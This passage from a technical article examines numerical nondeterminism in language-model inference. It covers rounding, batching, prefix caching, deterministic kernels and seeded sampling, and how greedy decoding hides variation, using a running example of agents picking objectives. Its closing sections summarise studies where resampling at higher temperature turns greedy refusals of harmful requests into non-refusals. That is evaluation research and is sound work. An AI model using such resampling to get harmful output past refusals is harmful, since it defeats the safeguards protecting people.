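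Only about 0.6% of tokens had a gap below 0.1, so rounding is very unlikely to change any given token. But a text of 1,000 tokens would contain about six such tokens, which is why long greedy texts so often diverge between runs. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) found that changes in graded answers were concentrated in texts with small gaps, but that text length predicted them almost as well. Rounding changed the grades of about 5% of answers on a set of hard maths problems, where a derivation could run to 4,096 tokens, but less than 0.5% on general-knowledge questions with short answers.

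### How often the text and the answer change

Yuan and colleagues measured how much results depend on the hardware. They ran four models on five sets of maths and programming problems in 12 configurations (every combination of two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes), and then compared three number formats. For a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, more than 90% of the answers to a set of 500 maths problems at some point diverged between configurations in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32.

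On a set of 30 competition problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems, across the 12 configurations in BF16, and zero in FP32. In BF16, the length of its answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The two models that did not write out long reasoning varied much less, with standard deviations in accuracy below 2 points.

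Two later studies kept the model fixed and looked for smaller disturbances. Rane used the serving program vLLM to ask a model with 4 billion parameters 3,380 benchmark questions at temperature zero. Restarting the server changed 24.6% of the texts but only 1.4% of the right-or-wrong grades. Sending the same questions in a different order changed 29.0% of the texts and 1.7% of the grades. With batch-invariant kernels, neither change altered any token.

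Ronan (2026), in *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From*, found larger effects on newer GPUs. In a preregistered experiment with 2,244 questions, restarting the server and keeping the same order changed at most 0.013% of grades on three types of GPU, but 2.7% on a fourth, a consumer card. Several other changes had effects of similar size to each other:

- Moving to a different type of GPU changed 3.8 to 5.0% of grades.
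- Shuffling the order of the requests changed 3.7 to 4.6%.
- Starting with an empty compile cache, the server's store of kernels it has already built, changed up to 4.7%.

In a separate exploratory test with a smaller model, Ronan reran the same questions on the same running server. Only 32% of the texts were identical, and 8.3% of the grades changed. Further checks showed that most of this noise came from how the server groups requests into batches as they arrive. The same server reproduced every text when it handled one request at a time. Batching was not the only cause. Batch-invariant kernels made three of the four GPU types agree exactly, but the output of the fourth still depended on the compile cache.

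In all three studies, the text changed far more often than the answer. In Rane's experiment, about one in 17 of the changed texts also had a different grade. This is somewhat reassuring for an experimenter who counts objectives and ignores wording. But differently worded derivations tend to reach the same answer because a maths problem has only one right answer, and a self-chosen objective lacks that constraint. The share of greedy runs that change objective, which none of the studies measured, could therefore be higher than these figures suggest.

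### Prefix caching and server state

Agent runs have an additional source of noise. An agent normally sends its whole transcript back to the model at every step, so most of each request repeats the one before. To save time, many servers use prefix caching, which keeps the intermediate results for text already processed and reuses them when a new request starts with the same text.

Prefix caching can change the order in which numbers are added, which wouldn't affect the result in exact arithmetic but can in floating point. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that processes text in blocks of 32 tokens. If it processes 128 tokens together, it needs four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the 48, so the sums are split in different places.

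Patodiya tested how much this matters with 80 episodes in which an agent used software tools over several turns. Everything ran at temperature zero with one request at a time, so neither the random draw nor the batch could vary. The 800 identical repeats mentioned above are these 80 episodes in ten configurations with the cache off. Turning the cache on changed the course of 36.2% of episodes for a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, and 75.0% with four-bit weights. A second experiment ran the episodes in ten random orders and gave similar averages of 37.4% and 82.5%. The first difference usually appeared within the first few of about ten requests, so it could affect most of the episode.

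Compact weights could make divergence more common either by producing more near-ties or by making the rounding differences larger. Patodiya's measurements favour the second explanation. Near-ties were about equally common in both formats. When the four-bit weights ran through kernels designed for 16-bit weights, the cache changed only 33.4% of episodes, about the same as for the original 16-bit model.

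Earlier requests can also affect a new run through the cache. One of the two serving programs in the study, llama.cpp, keeps a second store of whole conversations and reuses the one that best matches a new request. Repeating the same 80 four-bit episodes on the same server changed 31 of them with this store at its default setting, but only one with it switched off. When Patodiya restored the cache to the same state before each run, every run repeated exactly. The request and the cache together therefore fully determined the server's output, but a researcher usually sees only the request.

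Even a memoryless instance, with no access to text from earlier runs, may get slightly different scores because of what the server did before. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a paper on greedy decoding, adds that rounding differences persist in the stored results, so switching to processing one token at a time does not remove them.

Caching had no clear effect on accuracy. On 500 school maths problems with four-bit weights, it changed 45% of the texts but only 12 grades, improving nine and lowering three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

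### Noise in the probabilities

Above temperature zero, rounding affects the probabilities from which the software draws. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by running four models on four types of hardware, with each test question in a batch alongside 1, 3, 7 or 15 others. They repeated each run 50 times and recorded how much the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens varied, up to the point where any two runs produced different text.

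For about 90% of these tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities over the 50 runs were less than 0.01 percentage points apart. For about 1%, the difference reached 5 points. The larger differences occurred when a token's probability was between about 0.1 and 0.9, while probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed. All four models and all four types of hardware gave similar results.

The formula that converts scores into probabilities explains this pattern. If a token has probability p, a small shift d in its score changes its probability by about p(1 − p)d. A shift of 0.1 would add about 2.4 percentage points for the running example's objective A, which has a probability of 0.6, but only about 0.01 percentage points for a token at 0.999.

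Fu and colleagues conclude that the noise is likely to have a noticeable effect on text generated above temperature zero. It certainly affects the text of a particular run, but whether it affects the results of an experiment with many runs is less clear. In a second part of their work, Yuan and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0.7, averaged each model's accuracy over many runs, and compared the averages across six configurations. In BF16, with 16 runs of the 30 competition problems, the averages had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues warn that researchers who use BF16 may need substantially more runs to reach the same confidence.

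The variation that Yuan and colleagues found may be ordinary sampling error that a shared seed would otherwise have hidden. In FP32, one of the models had exactly the same average in all six configurations, so the random draws were probably the same each time. In BF16, rounding eventually changes a token, after which the rest of the text is effectively a new sample. With 30 problems and 16 runs, sampling error alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points, which is more than the variation observed in BF16. If so, numerical noise stops a seed from reproducing a run without making a set of independent runs less precise.

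### Background temperature

A service that varies at temperature zero looks a little like one that runs at a slightly higher temperature. Messina and Scotta (2026) use this resemblance to measure the variation in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*. For each set of serving conditions, such as hardware, batch size and load, they define the equivalent temperature as the one at which an ideal system without numerical noise would vary as much as the real system does at zero. The background temperature is the average equivalent temperature over the conditions in which the service runs.

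No ideal system exists, so they use a small model on a stable local setup as a stand-in. The main pilot experiment had four steps:

1. They took 200 questions and had the local model, SmolLM3-3B, answer each one 32 times at every temperature on a grid from 0 to 1. Each answer stopped after at most 32 tokens.
2. For each question and temperature, they recorded the share of runs that gave the most common answer, word for word. This gave them 200 shares for each temperature.
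3. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano the same questions 100 times each at temperature zero, through a commercial service, and recorded the same shares.
4. They looked for the temperature at which the local model's 200 shares were most like those of gpt-4.1-nano. To compare them, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones.

The best match was at a temperature of 0.05, where the distance was 0.12. With Llama-3.2-3B as the local model instead, the best match was at 0.10. They averaged the two and repeated the procedure for three other models, using only the first 30 questions:

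| Model at temperature zero | Estimate with SmolLM3 | Estimate with Llama 3.2 | Background temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| grok-3-mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding only swaps near-ties, whereas temperature affects every choice, but a very low temperature has little effect except at near-ties. At a temperature of 0.05, the second token would win 12% of the time if the gap were 0.1, but only about once in a million times at a gap of 0.69, which is the gap between A and B in the running example. Patodiya's four-bit data also fit the comparison between rounding and a low temperature fairly well. If we take a typical gap for each row of the table between 0.03 and 3, the swap rates correspond to temperatures of roughly 0.15 to 0.35. This spread may be due to the wide bands and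 the small counts in some of them.

A bigger problem with using an equivalent temperature is that sampling makes a new random draw every time, while rounding does not. Under fixed conditions, the model resolves a near-tie the same way in every run, but with a different batch or cache it may choose the other token every time. Fu and colleagues make the related point that temperature never changes which token is most likely, while numerical noise can. Suppose "know" and "have" are nearly tied on a server that always handles one request at a time. That server chooses the same word in every run, so its equivalent temperature is zero, but a second server that is just as consistent might always choose the other word. A single equivalent temperature cannot describe this difference between servers, and an average depends on which conditions the researcher includes.

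The estimates also depend on the local model and on the length of the answers. For gpt-4.1-nano, the estimates from the two local models differ by a factor of two because the models respond differently to temperature. The 32-token limit is a more serious weakness. The Feynman prompt produced 80 different texts in 1,000 completions, but all of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, so a 32-token limit would have hidden the variation and given an estimated background temperature of zero. The estimate of zero for claude-sonnet-4 is based on 30 short answers, which would have contained only about six near-ties if near-ties were as common there as in Patodiya's tests.

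Background temperature may still be useful for comparing two services when the prompts and answer lengths are the same. But it would be a mistake to predict how often an objective will recur by putting that value into the temperature formula.

### What the noise does to a recurrence count

If the context, tools and software stay the same, greedy runs differ only because of numerical noise. Its effect on the count depends on whether the top two tokens are nearly tied at any step that affects the choice of objective. In the simple version of the running example, a single token decides the objective, and A leads B by 0.69. With 16-bit weights, rounding typically shifts such a gap by about 0.03, so 100 greedy instances would almost certainly all choose A.

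The agent that first writes one of two opening thoughts, however, gives both thoughts equal probability, so rounding determines which one it writes, and that thought determines whether it chooses A or B. A hundred greedy instances could all choose A, all choose B, or split in any proportion, depending on how the server groups the requests. Another team running the same agent on a quieter server could get a very different count.

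At temperature 1, the same noise matters much less. If rounding changes each instance's probability of choosing A independently, and the changes average to zero, the count has exactly the same distribution as it would without noise. The count can be biased only if the noise shifts many instances' probabilities in the same direction. Even if every instance had A's score raised by 0.03, the expected count would rise only from 60 to about 61 out of 100, while random sampling alone gives the count a standard deviation of about 5. A shift of 0.16, typical of the four-bit weights, would raise the expected count to 64.

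A's score would have to rise by about 3.1 to move the expected count from 60 to the second team's 97. That is roughly 100 times the typical shift for 16-bit weights, so rounding is not a plausible explanation for that result. A temperature of 0.2 would easily produce it.

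## Exact replay and what it can show

Rounding hardly affects a count taken at temperature 1, but it stops researchers from reproducing individual runs, even with the same seed. An exact replay, a rerun that reproduces the earlier output bit for bit, requires control of both the arithmetic and the random draw.

### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that each sum runs in the same order, however many requests the server is handling. Three operations in a language model add up long lists of numbers, and each needs its own fix.

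RMSNorm rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the sum of their squares. A batch-invariant version can compute each token's whole sum on one core, even if that leaves other cores idle.

Matrix multiplication takes most of the computing time. The kernel that performs it divides the output matrix into tiles. Thinking Machines Lab's kernel uses the same tile size for every batch and never splits a sum among cores. Small batches therefore leave some cores idle, because they produce too few tiles to occupy every core.

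Attention is the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, so its sums get longer as the text does. Splitting these sums into sections saves a lot of time on long texts. If the kernel chooses the number of sections to suit the free cores, the boundaries change with the server's load. The fix is to keep the section size constant and let the number of sections vary. With sections of 2,048 tokens, a text of 6,000 tokens always splits into 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904.

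The scheduler can also move these boundaries, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang. Servers process long prompts in chunks, here of up to 8,192 tokens. Given two prompts of 6,000 tokens, the ordinary scheduler fills the first chunk with all of one prompt and the first 2,192 tokens of the other. This cuts the second prompt partway through a section, at a point that depends on the length of the first prompt. In deterministic mode, the scheduler cuts prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens.

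Even with batch-invariant kernels, the software may switch kernels when the batch changes, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang avoid this by allowing only one conservative kernel per operation. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps faster kernels and fixes only the few batch-dependent values that determine which kernel is used.

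### What it costs

Estimates of the slowdown from Thinking Machines Lab's kernels range from 20% to more than 100%, mostly because they measure different things. Thinking Machines Lab reports that a test job took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. The 61.5% overhead that LMSYS quotes is the extra time in the 42-second run. The 20% figure is the loss of speed in matrix multiplication alone, compared with Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss for the same kernel on a multiplication from Llama 3.1 8B, so this figure also varies widely.

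| System | Measured cost | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels in vLLM, 2025 | 62% more time | Ordinary vLLM |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | 24 to 46% more time, 34% on average | Ordinary SGLang |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, 2026 | 1.67 to 10.3 times the latency per token | Each program's ordinary mode |
| Detent, 2026 | 1.04 to 1.17 times the latency per token | Each program's ordinary mode |

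The lower two rows come from Xin and colleagues. Some of their highest figures for the built-in modes come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the server could handle them, so the queue kept growing. A researcher who starts a few hundred instances and waits for them all cares more about total throughput. In a test of that kind, Detent ran at 84 to 92% of ordinary SGLang's speed. The results also imply that SGLang's own deterministic mode takes about 25 to 55% longer than the ordinary one, which is close to LMSYS's result and acceptable for most experiments.

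### Checking the tokens afterwards

Gond and colleagues kept the fast kernels in LLM-42 and added a check. Their method relies on the fact that most kernels add in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape. It works like this:

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other requests, so the first new token is reproducible.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch happens to be running.
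3. It feeds those tokens back through the model in a single pass of fixed shape, with dummy tokens as padding if necessary. This is cheap because the model can check many positions at once.
4. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the checking pass's token at that point, and discards the rest.
5. It replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the checking pass, because rounding differences in them could affect later tokens.

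Each check produces at least one new token, so the process cannot get stuck. When every request had to be deterministic, the server recomputed at most 11% of tokens, and none in one of the eight workloads.

LLM-42's main advantage is that it adds overhead only to the requests that need determinism. When only one of 11 concurrent requests needed deterministic output, SGLang's deterministic mode cut total speed from 931 to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 reduced it only to 911. A repeated-instance experiment gains little from this, since every instance should be replayable. When Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and made all requests deterministic, its median response time was four to five times Detent's.

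Other systems keep the batch shape constant from the start. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to do this. *BlockLock* (2026) generates with a fixed batch of 256 slots, which wastes computation when few requests are running and does not guarantee the same output at other batch sizes.

### Higher precision and different GPUs

Another remedy is to make the rounding differences so small that they rarely matter. Yuan and colleagues report that running a model entirely in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time for the calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between hardware configurations.

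Higher precision makes swaps rarer but cannot rule them out. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the top two scores at 2.6 million positions. For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below a given size was roughly proportional to that size. Making the noise ten times smaller would therefore make swaps about ten times rarer.

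The same paper addresses differences in results between types of GPU, which batch-invariant kernels don't eliminate. Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that normally multiply matrices, round in undocumented ways that differ between generations. Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, avoids tensor cores by using only basic multiply-and-add instructions, whose results a published standard specifies to the last bit. Its order of addition depends only on the sizes of the matrices.

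Tests of ReproFuse used three models, four question sets and greedy decoding on three GPUs (the A100, L40S and H100). In ordinary BF16, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of questions, depending on the model and question set. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%. ReproFuse reduced it to zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. In the remaining combination, one maths problem out of more than a thousand had different text but the same answer. The cause was the attention step, which ReproFuse does not yet fix. This step still produces small differences in the H100's scores, so identical text across GPUs is very likely but not guaranteed.

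Cooper and colleagues also found a cause of divergence unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so runs on different days start from different text. When their tests ran over two days, up to 37.6% of questions appeared to diverge between GPUs for this reason alone. Replaying a run requires the full text that reached the model, including any parts the software added.

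### What vLLM and SGLang support

Both programs now offer deterministic inference as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature that works on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel hardware. According to an earlier version of the page, the feature required an H100 or newer. The tested models range from Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

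SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option with a choice of attention kernels. The choice matters for agents, which benefit greatly from prefix caching, because deterministic mode supports prefix caching with FlashAttention 3 and Triton but not with FlashInfer.

Some developers have built their own systems. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference, with minimal overhead. *Vosti* (2026) aims to prove formally that a server's output stays the same across batches and cache states, under stated assumptions. Researchers who use a commercial service cannot turn on any of these options, because only the server's operator controls them.

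### Replaying a run and replicating a finding

An exact replay lets other people confirm that a published transcript came from the named model and settings. They can also record things the original team did not, such as the probabilities of tokens that were not sampled. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, makes a related argument about how developers build models: nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so an auditor has to check that the stated inputs produce the stated outputs.

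Exact replay also lets a researcher change one thing and attribute any difference in the result to it. Suppose one instance in the running example reads a file called "inventory" and then chooses to catalogue the files (objective C). A researcher could replay the run up to that point, rename the file, and continue with the same seed. If the instance now writes a program instead, the new name must have caused the change. On an ordinary server, a change in the batch could also have caused it.

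This establishes a cause only within one run. Almost any edit shifts the scores a little, so even a trivial one could change the choice when two options are nearly tied. To find out whether the file's name generally leads the agent to choose C, the researcher would have to make the same edit in many runs with different seeds and compare the results with those of an irrelevant edit.

A replay provides no evidence that a result would recur. If a researcher runs the example agent once at temperature 1, happens to get C, and replays that run 1,000 times with the same seed on deterministic software, all 1,000 completions will choose C. They are copies of a single observation, which only rules out rates of C below about 2.5% with 95% confidence. The true rate is 10%. If 1,000 independent runs had all chosen C, the researcher could conclude at the same level of confidence that the rate was above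 99.6%.

Deterministic software can also hide how close a choice was in greedy runs. On an ordinary server, instances of the agent that first writes one of two equally likely thoughts might split between objectives A and B, which would at least show the researcher that the choice was close. With batch-invariant kernels, all the instances would agree on one objective, and a different set of kernels might make them all agree on the other.

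Conversely, a finding can replicate even if no run does. If a second team used different hardware and seeds and found A in 57 of 100 instances, the result would support a recurrence rate of about 60%, even if none of its transcripts matched the first team's. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls this stability in outcome frequencies distributional reproducibility and distinguishes it from bitwise determinism.

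### A different seed for each instance

Researchers can have both varied runs and exact replay if they use deterministic software and give each instance its own recorded seed. SGLang's seeded sampling shows how this works. For each candidate token, the software uses the seed to generate a noise value g, adds it to the token's score divided by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

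chosen token = the i with the largest z_i / T + g_i

The noise follows a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win with exactly the probability that the usual formula gives it. In the running example at temperature 1, the logarithms of the probabilities can serve as scores: −0.51 for A, −1.20 for B and −2.30 for C. Three seeds might then give these totals (the noise values are invented):

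| Seed | A: score + noise | B: score + noise | C: score + noise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −1.20 + 1.50 = 0.30 | −2.30 − 0.40 = −2.70 | B |
| 2 | −0.51 + 0.90 = 0.39 | −1.20 − 0.20 = −1.40 | −2.30 + 0.60 = −1.70 | A |
| 3 | −0.51 − 0.60 = −1.11 | −1.20 + 0.10 = −1.10 | −2.30 + 2.10 = −0.20 | C |

Over many seeds, A is chosen 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Seed 3 gives C in every replay, so another team can study that run without waiting for the rare objective to recur. A rounding shift of 0.03 would not change any of these three choices. Over thousands of tokens, however, some totals will be close enough for such a shift to change the choice, so the seed alone does not guarantee an exact replay.

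Xin and colleagues tested this combination on three models. For each one, all 512 runs at temperature 1 replayed bit for bit, even with different batches and cache states. They also found that seeded runs in SGLang's own deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p, but stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling. A team that wants to compare greedy and sampled instances should therefore run them separately. It should also set the seeds explicitly, because SGLang's deterministic mode otherwise uses 42 for every request.

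### The objection that determinism hides the distribution

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that deterministic inference conceals what matters most about a language model. A model defines a probability distribution over possible texts, and a single fixed output per prompt reveals almost nothing about the rest of it. Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic inference makes models look more reliable than they are, hides abilities that appear only in some attempts, and reduces many possible lines of reasoning to one. They are most concerned about safety, because a deterministic test may never produce a rare harmful response.

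One experiment compared two ways of testing 17 models on four language tasks. In the deterministic condition, each model answered once with greedy decoding. In the stochastic condition, it answered ten times at a temperature of about 0.7, and the researchers scored its most common answer. They divided each model's accuracy on reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 in the deterministic condition and 0.85 to 0.91 in the stochastic one. The other models mostly showed the same pattern.

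This comparison sets one greedy answer against a majority vote of ten sampled answers, so the gain could come from the sampling, the voting or both. It does not test deterministic software, and neither condition uses batch-invariant kernels. A deterministic server could run the stochastic condition with ten different seeds, and anyone could then replay all ten answers.

The disagreement is over the definition of bitwise determinism. Joshi and colleagues include greedy decoding (decoding without sampling) among its requirements, and they treat it as what the developers of batch-invariant kernels recommend. But making the numerics reproducible does not require greedy decoding. LMSYS had already added seeded sampling above temperature zero in September 2025, and vLLM's own example of batch invariance uses a temperature of 0.7.

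Deterministic kernels might change the distribution of a model's outputs. Xin and colleagues compared Detent with SGLang's deterministic mode, which uses different kernels, on 1,319 school maths problems. Accuracy differed by between −0.15 and 0.53 percentage points, which is within sampling error, and both were about as accurate as ordinary SGLang. These were greedy runs on questions with one right answer, so they are only indirect evidence on whether deterministic kernels change how often an agent chooses A, B or C.

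Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are valuable for debugging and regression testing. They object mainly to making these modes the norm for evaluation and deployment. Their warning does apply to a researcher who responds to unstable results by setting the temperature to zero and running each prompt once. In the simple version of the running example, that researcher would see objective A every time and never learn that B and C exist.

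## When greedy decoding hides variation

A researcher would learn little more from 100 greedy runs than from one. Greedy decoding shows which token is most probable at each step, but not by how much. Suppose a single token determines whether the model chooses objective A or B, and rounding never swaps the top two tokens. A model that gives A a probability of 51% and B 49% will then choose A in all 100 runs, and so will a model that gives A 99% and B 1%. At temperature 1, the first model would choose B in about half of its runs.

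*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the effect of greedy decoding as rounding. If a model answers a true-or-false question correctly with probability 0.6 at temperature 1, greedy decoding rounds that probability up to 1. It would round 0.4 down to 0. This can distort an average over many questions. In one of Miller's examples, the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the average score at temperature 1 is 67%. Three quarters of them are above 0.5, so the greedy score is 75%.

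Rounding also exaggerates the differences between questions. In the same example, the variance between questions rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. A repeated-instance experiment with several prompts would have the same problem. If one prompt leads to A 45% of the time and another 55% of the time, the two are nearly alike, but greedy runs would never produce A from the first and would always produce it from the second.

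### How the less likely objective can win

In these examples, each answer is a single token, so greedy decoding picks the more likely one. But if an objective can begin in several ways, greedy decoding may pick the less likely objective every time.

Suppose the agent in the running example chooses only between A (a program) and B (an essay). It opens A with "Build", "Code" or "Script", each with probability 0.2, and always opens B with "Reflect", which has probability 0.4. At temperature 1, 60% of instances choose A. Greedy decoding selects the most probable first token, "Reflect", so every instance chooses B.

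| Temperature | A (three openings) | B (one opening) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 32% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 91% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

At temperature 0.5, the formula squares each opening token's probability. A's three openings then have a total weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, and B's has 0.16. The two objectives are equally likely at a temperature of about 0.63, and B is more likely at lower temperatures. With the same model and prompt, a team sampling at temperature 1 could report that A appears in 60 of 100 instances, and a team using greedy decoding could report that it never appears.

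Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in multiple-choice tests in *Surface Form Competition*. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same thing but is not on the list. This leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so a wrong option such as "puddle" can score higher. Picking the most probable string therefore favours answers with few paraphrases. A greedy experiment has an equivalent bias towards objectives with one standard opening.

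A follow-up paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), identifies when this competition is harmless. If the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options, it cannot change which option wins. Similar reasoning applies to objectives. If one token has more than half the probability and determines the objective, all the other openings together cannot outweigh it. In the example, "Reflect" has a probability of only 0.4, so it does not meet this condition.

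The same reversal can happen for another reason in longer texts. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains that greedy decoding can miss a likely word that only becomes available after a less likely one. This can lead the agent that writes an opening thought before it chooses to pick B in every greedy run.

The greedy path may also be very unusual. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a text in which the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at every step. Sampling would choose that token ten times in a row in only about 3 of every 10,000 runs. A greedy transcript can therefore contain reasoning that sampled instances almost never produce, and that reasoning may not lead to the most common objective.

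### Cases in real models

This reversal occurs on some questions. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) gave four models coding problems, maths problems and questions about what characters in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate either started at 100% at temperature zero and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0%, rose to a peak and then fell.

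Many questions of the second type had their peak very close to temperature zero. These were mostly easy questions that the model often got right with a little randomness but always got wrong without it, so a greedy test would record them as complete failures. Since so little randomness is enough, the wrong path is probably only slightly more likely than a correct one.

The error can also go the other way. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, describe a school maths problem about a boy who has paid $60 for ten karate classes. His parents will not sign him up again if the cost per class he attends exceeds $10, and the question is how many classes he can miss. With greedy decoding, Qwen2-7B gave the right answer, 4, but 89% of 128 sampled answers were wrong, so a test using only greedy decoding would count as solved a problem the model usually gets wrong.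 The model also reached the greedy answer through faulty reasoning. It calculated that each class costs $6 and subtracted this from 10, which happens to give the right number.

Across whole benchmarks, Song and colleagues found that greedy decoding usually scored higher than the average of many samples at temperature 1. The gap was at most about three points on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. It was much larger for programming, where Llama-3-8B scored 58.5% with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling. The choice of method could also change which model scored higher. On one set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B beat Llama-3-8B under greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lost under sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

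### What differences between greedy reruns measure

On an ordinary server, greedy runs vary a little because of rounding, but the frequencies of their outputs are not the model's probabilities. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. Greedy decoding picks whichever word has the higher computed probability in each run, so the share of runs that produce "butter" need not be close to 0.499.

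Suppose 100 greedy reruns give "eggs" 80 times and "butter" 20 times. The split shows that the choice was close, but the 80% reflects how often the server's batching happened to result in "eggs". The model's own probability for "eggs" is about 50%.

Agreement between greedy reruns is also weak evidence that a choice was clear-cut. With 16-bit weights, rounding mostly swaps tokens whose scores are within a few hundredths of each other. A 51% to 49% split is a gap of 0.04, which rounding might reverse, but a 55% to 45% split is a gap of 0.2, which it would rarely reverse. So a hundred greedy runs could all be identical even if the model gave a second objective a 45% probability.

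### Refusals at temperature zero

Research on refusals gives some evidence of how much variation greedy decoding hides. A refusal, like an objective, can stay the same while the wording changes.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether each response refused, partly complied or complied. Larsen counted a request as flipped if its five responses at one temperature did not all receive the same label. On average across the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

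The seeds cannot explain the flips at temperature 0, because greedy decoding makes no random draws. One cause was probably rounding, since the server processed requests in batches without deterministic settings. All five responses were identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

The judge also caused some flips. It ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes gave different labels to identical responses. Among requests with five identical responses, this happened for 1 of 643 with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips came from the judge alone.

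The true number could be much higher. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen 2.5's requests, it would have produced about 51 of the 81 flips. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two of about 45, so rounding probably caused most of Llama's flips. These are rough estimates, because identical responses may be easier to judge than varied ones. A researcher who uses a language model to sort transcripts by objective should check whether it gives the same transcript the same label twice.

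Larsen also reports that a single run misclassifies 7.6% of requests. This figure covers only Llama and compares one response with the majority label across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, so it does not measure variation between runs at one temperature. When the temperature was fixed, a single response matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

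On this basis, Larsen recommends one sample per request for greedy tests. One sample is enough to learn what greedy decoding usually produces, but the 98.7% only measures agreement with other greedy runs. A model that refuses a request in 55% of runs at temperature 1 could refuse it in every greedy run, and the test would look perfectly reliable.

### What sampling finds after a safe greedy answer

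Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) compared greedy and sampled responses in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They gave seven models 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models were supposed to answer. For each prompt, they collected a greedy response and ten samples at each of three temperatures. Three judge models then voted on whether each response was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

When a model answered a prompt harmlessly under greedy decoding, it rarely gave a harmful answer to that prompt under sampling. Even at temperature 2, only 0.72 to 1.40% of samples for these prompts were harmful, depending on the model. Howard and colleagues conclude that the risk is low for such prompts.

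Greedy refusals were less stable. At temperature 1, between 3 and 17% of the prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. At temperature 2, 14.5 to 38% did. Not all of these responses were harmful, because the models had also refused some harmless prompts.

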